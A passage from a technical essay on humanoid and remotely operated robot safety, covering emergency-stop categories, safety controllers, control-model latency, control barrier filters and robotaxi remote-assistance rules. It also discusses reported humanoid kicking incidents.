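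Even so, a release within 0.3 seconds is well inside the half-second period when the higher limit applies. An alert remote operator's command would arrive at 0.55 seconds, just after that period had ended, and the robot would still have to move. Until then, only a motor torque cap or an onboard reaction could keep the force down. An operator could still help if the robot had stopped safely but its software could not work out how to free the person.

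### The child kicked in Xinjiang

In 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a child in the stomach during a public show in China's Xinjiang region. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms). The child doubled over in pain but was not seriously injured.

Prada's article mentions engineers who thought the robot was working as intended. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, cites the news agency Yonhap as reporting that the boy leaned in close while the robot was performing a spinning kick. The child's parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not acting autonomously, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026).

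None of these reports gives the speed of the kick or the time between the boy's approach and the impact, so they do not establish whether an operator or an onboard function could have stopped the leg in time.

There was too little space between the robot and the audience. If the kick was part of the routine, the robot's balance and motors may have been working normally, and a momentum observer would have detected nothing until the foot reached the boy. Limiting the speed would also have been difficult, since a fast kick was the point of the show. A barrier beyond the reach of the robot's leg would have protected the boy without anyone having to react, as long as the robot did not cross it.

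Lim also reports that in March a G1 swung its arm during a dance at a festival and injured a child. If so, movements other than kicks can also injure people. A robot running any programmed routine with large, fast movements needs a clear area around it, or sensors that can stop the routine when somebody comes too close.

### The kick in Shaoxing

On 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand during a test in Shaoxing, China. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The developers blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor.

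Reports differ on who made the robot. The Greek news site iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026), which seems to describe the same test, calls it a Unitree robot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes it to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and says the robot was supposed to mimic human movements.

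This operator stood next to the robot and had no network delay, but the first kick still left them without the remote control. The reports do not say whether the remote had a stop button, whether the operator tried to press it, or how much time passed between the two kicks.

A hand-held control is useful in an emergency only if the person holding it is out of the robot's reach, so the separation distance applies to the operator too. A remote operator would have kept hold of the controls, but even with the best-case delay, the robot could have kept kicking for at least another half a second.

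The second kick also suggests that no onboard function stopped the robot after the first contact. A collision detector could have reacted to the first kick, though perhaps not reliably. If a faulty sensor caused the kick, a detector that relied on the same sensor might have failed too. The robot was presumably standing on one leg when its foot hit the remote control, so cutting the power at that moment could have made it fall on the operator.

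## Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power could have toppled the robot in Shaoxing onto its operator, but it is the normal way to make a machine safe. A conveyor without power coasts to a halt. A typical industrial arm has spring-loaded brakes that need electricity to stay open, so cutting the power locks its joints. The machine then needs no power, sensors or software to stay still, and few later faults can set it moving again.

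A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so its safe state is to stand still with its motors, sensors and balance software working. Machinery standards, however, assume that a machine is safest with its power off. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

### Three categories of stop

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

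- Category 0 removes power from the motors at once.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then removes power.
- Category 2 uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, and neither suits a humanoid on its feet. Category 0 cuts power immediately, so the robot falls. Category 1 cuts power after a controlled stop, so the robot still falls unless it first gets into a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting on the floor. Category 2 keeps the motors powered so the robot can stay standing, but a fault in the balance software could still make it fall.

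The Unitree G1 humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested at Siemens stops by standing still with its motors on. They tentatively compare this to Category 1 but leave the classification open, because it depends on whether and when the power goes off. If the power stays on, Category 2 fits better.

### Safety controllers, performance levels and watchdogs

A safety controller is a separate, certified computer that can slow or stop the robot regardless of what the robot's main software does. In factories it is usually a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a rugged computer that reads inputs such as an emergency button and runs a short, fixed program that needs no information about the robot's task.

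Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. The level depends on how often the function fails dangerously. A failure is dangerous if, for example, pressing the stop button would no longer stop the machine. Level d allows less than one such failure per million hours, and level e less than one per ten million. Engineers calculate these rates from component failure data, the amount of redundancy, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and the chance that a single cause disables both halves of a redundant pair.

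Ding and colleagues cite an emergency stop for a conventional machine in which the button, the safety controller and two power switches together fail dangerously about 7 times per billion hours, well within performance level e. The humanoid cannot use the power switches, so its stop relies on balance software whose failure rate nobody has established. The complete stop therefore has no performance level, however reliable the button and the controller are.

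A safety controller also has to handle lost messages, so it uses a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer runs out, the watchdog triggers a preset reaction without waiting for a command. Safety protocols number their messages and add checksums so that repeated or corrupted messages don't count as valid.

If the preset reaction to a lost connection is to cut the power, a conveyor stops harmlessly, but a humanoid falls over even if the Wi-Fi drops only briefly.

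### How Agility changed Digit's stops

Agility Robotics met this problem in its own humanoid, Digit. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, from mid-2026, describes how the stops developed:

1. Up to the third generation, a remote emergency stop was Digit's only certified kind of protection. The company mentions a 2023 deployment at Amazon as one that taught it what industrial customers require.
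2. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with it failed, Digit fell over, which created a risk that the company had not previously accounted for.
3. The next version had a safety PLC on board and a Category 1 stop, which also worked when the connection dropped. Staff on site received a hand-held control.
4. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit at a customer's site worked behind physical barriers.

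Digit most likely fell at the second stage because it lost power when the messages stopped, though the account does not explain exactly why.

Robotics and Automation News (2025) covered the third set of changes in April 2025. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that the onboard PLC's safety functions meet performance level d. That rating applies to those functions and does not show how reliably Digit stays upright while stopping.

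Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 and plans to ship it in 2027 (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). The robot uses its own sensors and an onboard computer to look for people, then steers around them, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as somebody comes round a corner. Sitting reduces how far the robot can fall and may let it switch off its motors safely, but it has to finish sitting down before the person reaches it.

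### Evidence from outside the company

Most of this history is Agility's own account, and heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes the same Category 1 stop, apparently from the company's announcement. There is some outside evidence that the danger was real, although it confirms only that a Digit fell and not why. Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* reports that the founder, Rodney Brooks, was very close to a Digit when it fell several years ago and has not approached a walking one since.

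As Agility's chief product officer, Melonee Wise told a conference audience that humanoids across the industry lacked even a basic red button to stop the robot, according to Tech Briefs.

There is less independent evidence for Digit 5. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, confirms that earlier models had to stay behind barriers and warns that humanoids with legs remain a bigger risk near people than similar robots with wheels. It also quotes an Agility executive explaining that the barriers have to go because a warehouse cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. The company therefore has a strong commercial reason to present the new model as safe.

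Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation with its customers. That is too few to confirm level d, which requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even if no safety function had failed in that time, the record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one per 22,000 hours. Confirming level d from experience alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure.

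Certification could help fill this gap. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* reports that Agility is using an NVIDIA laboratory to inspect Digit's safety software before an outside body decides on final certification. NVIDIA also supplies the computer on which Digit 5 detects people, so the outside body's decision will be more credible than the laboratory's inspection.

### Losing the connection without falling

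The best evidence that a humanoid can survive a lost connection comes from Siemens, where Ding and colleagues had their G1 carry small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses its beams, guarded the open side of the cell. The safety controller was outside the robot, as in Agility's second design, and communicated with it over industrial Wi-Fi.

The researchers broke the connection in four ways, including switching off the wireless access point and stopping the safety controller, and tried each three times. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, but they suggest that a safety controller can be outside the robot, as long as the robot can stand still on its own when the messages stop.

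The robot's own movement accounts for most of the delay when somebody crosses the light curtain:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Safety controller reads the signal and decides | 19–50 ms |
| Message crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the watchdog acts |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stable stand | 300–1,000 ms |

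Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the total when the wireless delay is normal. With the full 192 ms wireless delay, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 metres in that time, and the whole cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres.

Braking harder would not necessarily help, because stopping too abruptly can knock the robot off balance. If one foot is in the air when the command arrives, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stop.

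### Moments when a stop fails

Some movements leave the robot no safe way to stop. Long and colleagues, whose stopping controller became unreliable at 2 to 3 m/s, started a simulated G1 from 179,650 postures and movements recorded from people. It stopped upright in 96.4% of them. On a real G1, 5 of 90 stops failed during the three easiest of five motions, but 28 of 30 failed during the hardest. (The researchers inferred these failures from the robot's own estimates, since they had not recorded its pose.)

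The system also predicts whether a stop will work. If it predicts failure, the robot stops trying to stay upright, and its joints only resist movement as it falls. In one simulated test, the system correctly predicted failure for 766 of the 797 stops that would have failed, but it also predicted failure for 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. If the robot falls every time the system predicts failure, it falls nearly three times as often as it would by always trying to stop. This is worthwhile only if the deliberate falls do much less damage than falls after failed stops, which the test did not measure.

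A robot can also stay upright but hit something as it stops. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied a G1 that took objects from a conveyor cart. Its emergency stop moved the arms to a standard posture regardless of what was around them. In simulation, stopping would have caused a collision or a fall at about 28% of evenly sampled moments. The usual failure was the arms hitting something while the feet were still, especially as the robot picked up or put down an object.

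A neural network trained to recognise these unsafe moments in advance identified 94% of them in recordings from a real robot, but also raised false alarms at 30% of the safe moments. With a stricter setting in simulation, it caught more than 99% of unsafe moments but raised false alarms at 38% of safe ones.

Sun, Pan and colleagues argue that catching 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, a level on a certification scale similar to performance levels. Ding and two others worked on both papers, but the later one more cautiously describes such a network as giving a probability rather than a guarantee that anyone could certify. The cautious view is more convincing, because accuracy in simulation does not show how often the network's computer or sensors will fail.

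### Emergency stops on the road

Remotely driven cars have a similar problem, although they do not need to balance. Many designs brake to a standstill as soon as the connection drops. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, argue that this can be dangerous because the driver behind cannot anticipate the stop. That driver may see a red light or a pedestrian, but cannot see that the car ahead has lost its connection.

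In hundreds of simulated situations based on drone recordings of a straight city street, a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked while a human driver followed. Collision rates were high whenever the car in front braked substantially.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 10 metres apart. If both can brake at 8 m/s² and the second driver reacts after one second, the second car needs 14 metres more than the first to stop, so it hits the first car. If the first car brakes at only 3 m/s², the second driver can stop in time, but the first car then travels 32 metres instead of 12 with nobody steering it.

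Other researchers have proposed a "free corridor" for the area in front of a remotely driven car. The operator's screen shows the path the car would follow if the connection failed, and the operator must keep that path clear. This resembles keeping a humanoid in states from which it can stop. However, the corridor does not protect the car behind, and a pedestrian may step into the corridor after the connection fails.

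Brettin and colleagues also reject leaving the car to its driver-assistance features. Lane keeping needs a human supervisor, and automatic emergency braking is meant to prevent or soften an imminent crash, so it cannot take over the driving.

A later version of *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* notes that Germany's remote-driving regulation requires a system for a "minimal risk manoeuvre" but does not specify what that system must be able to do. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a British standard goes further and requires the vehicle to have enough self-driving ability to carry out the manoeuvre when the link fails. It also warns that stopping in a straight line is often not low-risk.

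A humanoid needs at least as much onboard ability, because it has to keep balancing after it stops.

### Cameras that can switch protection off

NVIDIA has published a design in which cameras on a building can mute a vehicle's onboard protection and later restore it. Its example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors may wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The cameras mute this protection when the forklift is inside and nobody is in the loading area. If a worker walks into that area, the system restores it.

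Several checks guard against bad data:

- A monitor looks for blocked cameras, dropped connections and unfamiliar images, such as those from a room where the lights have dimmed. If it finds a problem, the system restores the forklift's onboard protection.
- A second program combines reports from several cameras. It passes on only those with high confidence and discards any that arrive too late, judging by their timestamps.
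- A third program decides whether to mute the protection, restore it, change the speed or stop the vehicle. It runs on a separate part of the chip with its own power and clock.

It is sensible to discard an old report that the area is clear, because somebody may have walked in since. Discarding an old report that a person has entered is riskier. If the system does that and changes nothing else, the protection stays muted with a worker in the area. The confidence threshold creates the same risk when a camera detects someone with only moderate confidence. A late or uncertain warning should therefore restore protection. NVIDIA allows developers to customise this logic, so the result depends partly on each installation. The timestamps help only if the clocks are synchronised.

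If the link to the forklift fails while the protection is muted, the command to restore protection cannot get through. Permission to mute therefore has to expire, and an onboard watchdog has to restore protection unless a new permission arrives first.

The permission's age should count from when the cameras took the picture. Suppose the permission lasts 0.5 seconds, and the link fails as somebody walks towards the forklift at 1.6 m/s while it approaches them at 1 m/s. The gap between them shrinks by 1.3 metres before the onboard protection returns, and the forklift then still has to detect the person and brake. The monitored area has to be large enough to allow for this.

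TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the safety concept for the forklift. The inspection supports the design, but each warehouse still has to show that its own cameras, network and vehicles are fast enough.

Outside cameras are less risky when they can only add protection. If a camera detects somebody behind a shelf, it can signal the robot to slow down, and if the connection fails, the robot still has all its onboard protection. Koetsier reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics, a safety company, on a hand-held stop control and on systems that give Digit 5 information from beyond its own sensors. Even an added stop command has to make a humanoid stop without losing its balance.

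### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

The existing industrial standards were not written for robots that have to balance. A proposal for a new standard, published by MTA, a British trade association, lists the gaps. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to factories.

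Agility is helping to write the new standard, ISO 25785-1, which was a working draft in June 2025. In June 2026, ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it as a committee draft on which consultation had begun. A public enquiry draft normally follows, so publication was still some way off. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a parallel project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026.

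The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. So it would not cover NEO in a home, or a factory humanoid steered entirely by remote control. ISO 13482 covers household robots, and ISO's *Safety requirements for service robots* listed a new edition of it as a final draft in June 2026.

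Xinhua (2026) reports that China's industry ministry is inviting comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one each on mechanical and electrical safety.

According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), an earlier Chinese standard requires a humanoid to enter a safe state when it loses its connection. The article gives freezing in place and slowly lowering the arms as examples. Freezing is safe only if the humanoid has both feet on the ground and its motors stay on.

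## Fast protection beneath a slow learned controller

Stopping the robot is a last resort, so its ordinary control software usually has to prevent failures. In many recent robots, this software includes a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motion. The model works without a remote human, but it can still be too slow to prevent a fast failure, even when it runs on the robot itself.

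### Layers that run at different speeds

Large networks take longer to calculate an answer than small ones, so robot makers often divide the work. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers in the company's humanoid:

- System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, and passes on a goal such as carrying the bowls to the counter.
- System 1 combines this goal with camera images and touch readings, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second.
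- System 0, the whole-body controller, makes the joints follow these targets while keeping the robot balanced. It updates its commands 1,000 times a second.

Electronics in each joint then control the motor current, usually at a higher rate still.

System 0 has only 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Figure's *Helix* describes the first version of the software, in which System 2 had 7 billion parameters and ran seven to nine times a second.

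The layers can also run on different computers. In *LeVERB* (2025), the vision-language layer of a Unitree G1 ran about 10 times a second on a desktop PC, while a smaller neural network on the robot controlled the whole body 50 times a second. The part that kept the robot upright therefore needed no network link.

### Action chunks and outdated images

Inference, the calculation that turns an image into motion, causes much of the delay. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives inference times for Physical Intelligence's model π0.5, and *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives them for its successor, π0.6. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) and *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) give timing figures for models from Google DeepMind and Xiaomi.

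| Model | Where it runs | Delay from image to new motion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics | Cloud, with a small decoder on the robot | About 250 ms |
| π0.6 | Remote server | 108 ms on average |
| π0.5 | Computer on the local network | 86–96 ms |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Desktop graphics card | 80 ms for inference alone |

Google DeepMind has since released a second generation of models, which The Next Web covered in July 2026 in *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. One of them runs on the robot, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes. This removes the network delay but not the inference time. Faster chips will help, but Black, Galliker and Levine expect the best models to keep growing.

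A model that needs 100 ms per calculation cannot produce one command every 20 ms, so it calculates a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk, from a single image. For π0.5, a chunk contains 50 commands at intervals of 20 ms, or one second of motion. In the usual set-up, the robot carries out the first 25 and then pauses while the model calculates a new chunk from a new image.

Gemini Robotics also works in chunks, and its paper gives an "effective control frequency" of 50 Hz. This is how often the robot receives a command. The model processes new images less often, so the robot can respond much more slowly than 50 Hz suggests. If something goes wrong just after the camera takes an image, the model cannot respond until it has processed the next one:

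*longest response time = time between the images it uses + delay from image to new motion*

For π0.5 in the usual set-up, the images are about 0.59 seconds apart, and the delay brings the total to 0.68 seconds. An alert remote operator's command can arrive in 0.55 seconds.

Some robots use longer chunks. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran Gemini Robotics On-Device on a Unitree G1 in 1.6-second chunks, and the robot finished each chunk before the model planned again. If a pan fell from a worktop just after the camera took an image, it would hit the floor more than a second before the model could respond. The whole-body controller would keep the robot balanced in the meantime, but it would not try to catch the pan.

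### Shorter delays and their limits

Black, Galliker and Levine reduced the problem with real-time chunking, in which the model calculates the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The model keeps the commands that the robot will have used by the time the calculation ends, and fits the rest of the new chunk to them. If each calculation started as soon as the last one finished, the longest response time would be roughly 0.22 seconds.

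The tests covered six tasks with a two-armed robot, including striking a match and folding laundry. Adding 100 or 200 ms of delay did not reduce how much of a task the robot completed per minute, but another method, which averaged overlapping chunks, made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. These results are good evidence that a robot can work smoothly despite delay, but weaker evidence about accidents, because no task required it to catch a falling object or avoid a person.

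*VLASH* (2025) corrects for another effect of delay. By the time a chunk is ready, the robot has moved since the model received the image. The method estimates the robot's new position from the commands it is carrying out, and plans from there. It cannot do the same for a child who has started running, because the robot's commands contain no information about how the child will move.

Delay also varies. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) attributes this to changes in network speed, competition for the graphics processor and queues of waiting commands. Black, Ren and colleagues trained π0.6 to handle delays of up to 200 ms, nearly twice its average, but a protective function has to meet its deadline even in the worst case.

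A new image does not guarantee a useful response either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, π0.5 sometimes lost its grip on a bottle, which tipped over, and then made the insertion motion with an empty hand. The Gemini model more often tried the grasp again. Both used the same chunk length, so the difference probably came from the models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the Gemini model retried more often because of its broader training.

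Even 0.22 seconds is too slow for a dropped object, which falls past a fingertip in 64 ms, or for a blow to a hand, which can peak in 4.3 ms. Grip reflexes and fast balance control can prevent some of these failures. Collisions are harder to prevent because the fastest control layer often has no information about the robot's surroundings. Gadde, Mailk and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets*, write that most whole-body controllers do not account for the shape of the scene. If the layer above sets a target for the hand, such a controller will move the hand towards it even if somebody's head is in the way.

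### The control barrier condition

A safety filter checks each command just before the robot carries it out and replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe one. The filter does not need to interpret the task, so it can run much more often than a vision-language-action model.

One common type uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from breaking a safety rule. If the rule is to keep a minimum distance from people, the function is:

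*h = d − d_min*

Here *d* is the current distance between the hand and the person, and *d_min* is the minimum. The spare distance *h* is positive when the hand is far enough away, zero at the boundary and negative when the hand is too close. The control barrier condition limits how fast *h* may shrink:

*rate of change of h ≥ −λ × h*

The constant *λ* (lambda) sets how early the filter slows the hand as it approaches a person. With a smaller *λ*, the hand starts slowing down farther away and brakes more gently.

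Suppose the minimum distance is 0.2 metres, *λ* is 2 per second, and the hand moves straight towards the person at speed *v*. If the person stands still, *h* shrinks at speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v ≤ λ × h*. If the person walks towards the hand at speed *w*, *h* shrinks at *v + w*, and the condition becomes *v ≤ λ × h − w*.

| Distance | Spare distance *h* | Limit if the person stands still | Limit if the person approaches at 1.6 m/s |
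|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | 1.6 m/s | Stop |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m/s | Retreat at 0.8 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | Retreat at 1.4 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | Stop | Retreat at 1.6 m/s |

If the learned controller commands 0.5 m/s towards a person standing still, the filter does nothing until the robot's hand is 0.45 metres away. It then lowers the speed steadily, and in theory the hand never crosses the 0.2-metre boundary.

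A humanoid needs many such conditions at once, one for each part of its body and each nearby obstacle. The filter looks for the set of joint speeds that satisfies all of them and differs least from the original command:

*minimise (u − u_ref)², subject to every barrier condition*

The original command is *u_ref*, and *u* is the command that the robot carries out.

Researchers have begun to put such filters under vision-language-action models. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes control barrier functions as fast to compute and cites several earlier examples. In a real-world test in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a robot knocked over a bottle when running without a filter and went around it when running with one. That filter checked a whole action chunk at a time. If the robot carries out the chunk without further checks, somebody can reach into its path after the chunk has been checked, so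 the filter also needs to check each command against new distance measurements.

### SPARK's tests on a humanoid

SPARK (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a free toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University for building and comparing safety filters for humanoids. It represents a Unitree G1 as spheres around the arms, hands and torso, most with a radius of 5 or 6 cm. The filter calculates the distance from these spheres to every obstacle, and between parts of the robot that could hit each other.

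They compared five filters in simulation. The robot had to reach a target within 200 steps without a collision. In some tests its base was fixed and it could move only its arms and waist, while in others it could also move around. The table shows the success rates of three filters. The sublevel safe set filter applies the barrier condition only once the robot has reached the boundary. The sliding mode filter pushes the robot away from whichever danger is greatest.

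| Robot and obstacles | Control barrier | Sublevel safe set | Sliding mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile, 10 stationary | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mobile, 50 stationary | 93% | 93% | 63% |
| Mobile, 10 moving | 88% | 100% | 98% |
| Mobile, 50 moving | 85% | 85% | 47% |
| Fixed, 10 stationary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed, 50 stationary | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Fixed, 10 moving | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| Fixed, 50 moving | 48% | 80% | 95% |

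No filter was best in every setting. With the control barrier filter on the fixed robot, the score for avoiding obstacles, where 1 means no collisions, fell from 0.87 with 10 stationary obstacles to 0.24 with 10 moving ones. Many of the failures with moving obstacles therefore probably involved contact, although a robot could also fail by getting stuck before reaching its target, which may be harmless. The sliding mode filter succeeded in 95% of the same settings, so most of these failures were avoidable.

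These results may overstate how well the filters work, because the researchers tuned each one separately for each task. The best value of *λ* ranged from 0.5 to 100, and a robot in a kitchen may not have the right value for whatever happens next. The simulation also moved the robot's base directly instead of making its legs walk, so it did not test whether a sudden dodge would make the robot fall.

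Sun, Chen and colleagues then tried SPARK on a real G1. An Apple Vision Pro headset tracked a person's hands, and the robot moved its arms and waist away when a hand came too close, whether its task was to hold still or to move its own hand in a circle. It went back to its task once the person's hand had withdrawn. These case studies do not give a success rate. They also used a different one of the five filters, the safe set algorithm, so they are not direct evidence for the control barrier version.

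Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, at Washington University in St. Louis, later tested SPARK's filters under harder conditions by varying the number of stationary obstacles around a simulated G1 (*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, 2026). With the control barrier filter, the robot was in collision for 0 time steps when there were 5 obstacles, 35 when there were 15 and 106 when there were 30. With an older method that treats obstacles as if they repelled the robot, it was in collision for 646 time steps when there were 30 obstacles.

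Some runs also repeatedly produced the message "No Solution". This can happen when moving away from one obstacle brings the robot too close to another, so that no command satisfies every condition. Ghosh and colleagues did not count how often it happened. A filter on a real robot needs a fallback when this happens, such as a controlled stop.

### What a filter cannot prevent

A filter can only keep the robot away from things that sensors detect. In SPARK's tests on a real robot, the headset supplied the position of the person's hands, but few people will wear one while cooking. The robot would need to find their hands with its own cameras, and a cupboard door or the robot's arm may block the view.

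Old measurements cause similar errors. If the distance measurement is 0.1 seconds old, a person walking at 1.6 m/s has come 0.16 metres closer, which uses up most of the 0.2-metre minimum in the example. Ghosh and colleagues simulated noisy and delayed measurements and found that the effects differed between filters, though they call these results preliminary.

The filter also cannot make the robot brake harder than its motors allow. SPARK assumes that the robot reaches any commanded speed immediately, which Sun, Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. In the one-dimensional example, the hand has to brake at *λ × v*. At 0.5 m/s with a *λ* of 2, that is 1 m/s². With a *λ* of 100, the filter does not intervene until the hand is 5 mm from the boundary, and then requires braking at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity. An arm that can brake at only 5 m/s² would overshoot the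 boundary by about 2 cm. If somebody walks into the robot's reach, the robot may have to retreat at 1.6 m/s, which may be impossible with a worktop behind it.

A filter that models only the robot's body also ignores whatever the robot is holding, such as a pan. Gadde and colleagues' alternative, a learned layer around the whole-body controller, includes held objects when it checks for collisions. They tested it in simulation and demonstrated it on a real Digit robot.

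A distance rule can permit movements that are bad ideas. A robot following one could pour boiling water into a cracked cup or leave a knife where a toddler can reach it, as long as nobody was too close at the time. The rule could also stop the robot from handing somebody a cup, unless the robot relaxed the minimum distance around their hand and relied on speed and force limits instead.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that accept rules in ordinary language and use camera images to apply them. The simulated tests included keeping away from named objects and stacking coloured blocks in a given order. This widens the range of rules a filter can enforce, but someone still has to think of each rule, such as one about a knife.

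### Checking a remote operator's commands

The same filter can check a remote operator's commands, because its calculation does not depend on their source. These commands need checking at least as much as the learned controller's do. Even in the best case, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.88 metres before the operator's command arrives, so a movement that looked safe on the screen may make the robot hit them.

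A shorter paper, also called *SPARK*, describes a test of this on the real G1. One person controlled the robot's arms to pick up drink cans from a table while another person reached for the same cans. The filter overrode the operator's commands until the danger had passed, then let them through again. In a simulation from the longer paper, an operator moved the hand targets out through the side of a cabinet, but the robot's hands stayed inside.

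When the filter overrides an operator, the robot stops following commands, and the operator may think it has lost its connection. An on-screen message could show that the filter overrode the command and which obstacle caused it to do so.

The filter can also block a movement that would help. If the robot has pinned somebody's arm against a worktop, raising the robot's hand may free the arm but bring the hand closer to the person's face. A strict distance rule might then allow no movement. The operator would need a way to relax that rule for a slow release while keeping the limits on speed and force.

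## Failures that leave time for a remote human

Some failures do no harm as long as the robot keeps still, so a remote human can deal with them even if the answer takes minutes. Examples from a home include:

- **A blocked path.** A laundry basket stands in the hallway, and the robot cannot tell whether it may push the basket aside.
- **An unknown object.** The robot finds part of a blender on the worktop and does not recognise it.
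- **An ambiguous instruction.** Somebody says "put that away" when there are three things on the table.
- **A robot at rest that cannot continue.** The robot has let go of a jammed drawer, and its software has no other way to open it.

These failures are slow because the robot can hold a stable state by itself, where the danger does not grow while it waits. The time-to-harm is then at least as long as the stable state lasts.

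How long a stopped robot can wait for a remote human depends as much on its surroundings as on its posture. A robot that stands still in front of a hob because it doesn't recognise the controls may be balanced, but the oil in the pan keeps getting hotter. A driverless car can wait a long time at the kerb but not in a freeway lane, where a driver approaching from behind at 65 mph covers 29 metres every second.

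### The robotaxi companies' rules

The seven companies' letters to Senator Markey are the best documentation of how such requests work. Motional's letter describes a typical exchange. A car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a remote agent its view of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it can do so safely. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

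In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These are shares of the total, so they do not show whether remote interactions have become less frequent.

Three other companies state rules that separate remote help from urgent safety functions, and each rule has a different effect on the time test.

Waymo explains in its letter that requests to remote agents "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". This rule keeps failures with a short time-to-harm away from the remote agent but doesn't lengthen that time, so the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

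Zoox writes that its staff need not respond in real time to avoid a collision, because the car can pull over without them. Pulling over leaves much more time before harm could occur. The company adds that the car would not follow advice based on an outdated view of the road if that advice conflicted with its actual surroundings. May Mobility's system similarly blocks expired commands.

Aurora has the most explicit rule, which Interiano sets out. A truck has to stay safe even if nobody replies, so it has to reach a place where it can wait indefinitely, for example by pulling off the freeway.

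The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that such promises assume the car can get off the road without guidance. The objection is reasonable, because whatever the car failed to handle may also stop it from pulling over. Waymo has a tool for one version of this problem. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo had never used this tool outside training when it wrote to the senator in February 2026.

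### Tesla's speed limits

Tesla goes further and allows remote control, but only when every other kind of help has failed. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Another passage requires the car to be stationary when the operator takes over. The software first checks the connection and the car's condition.

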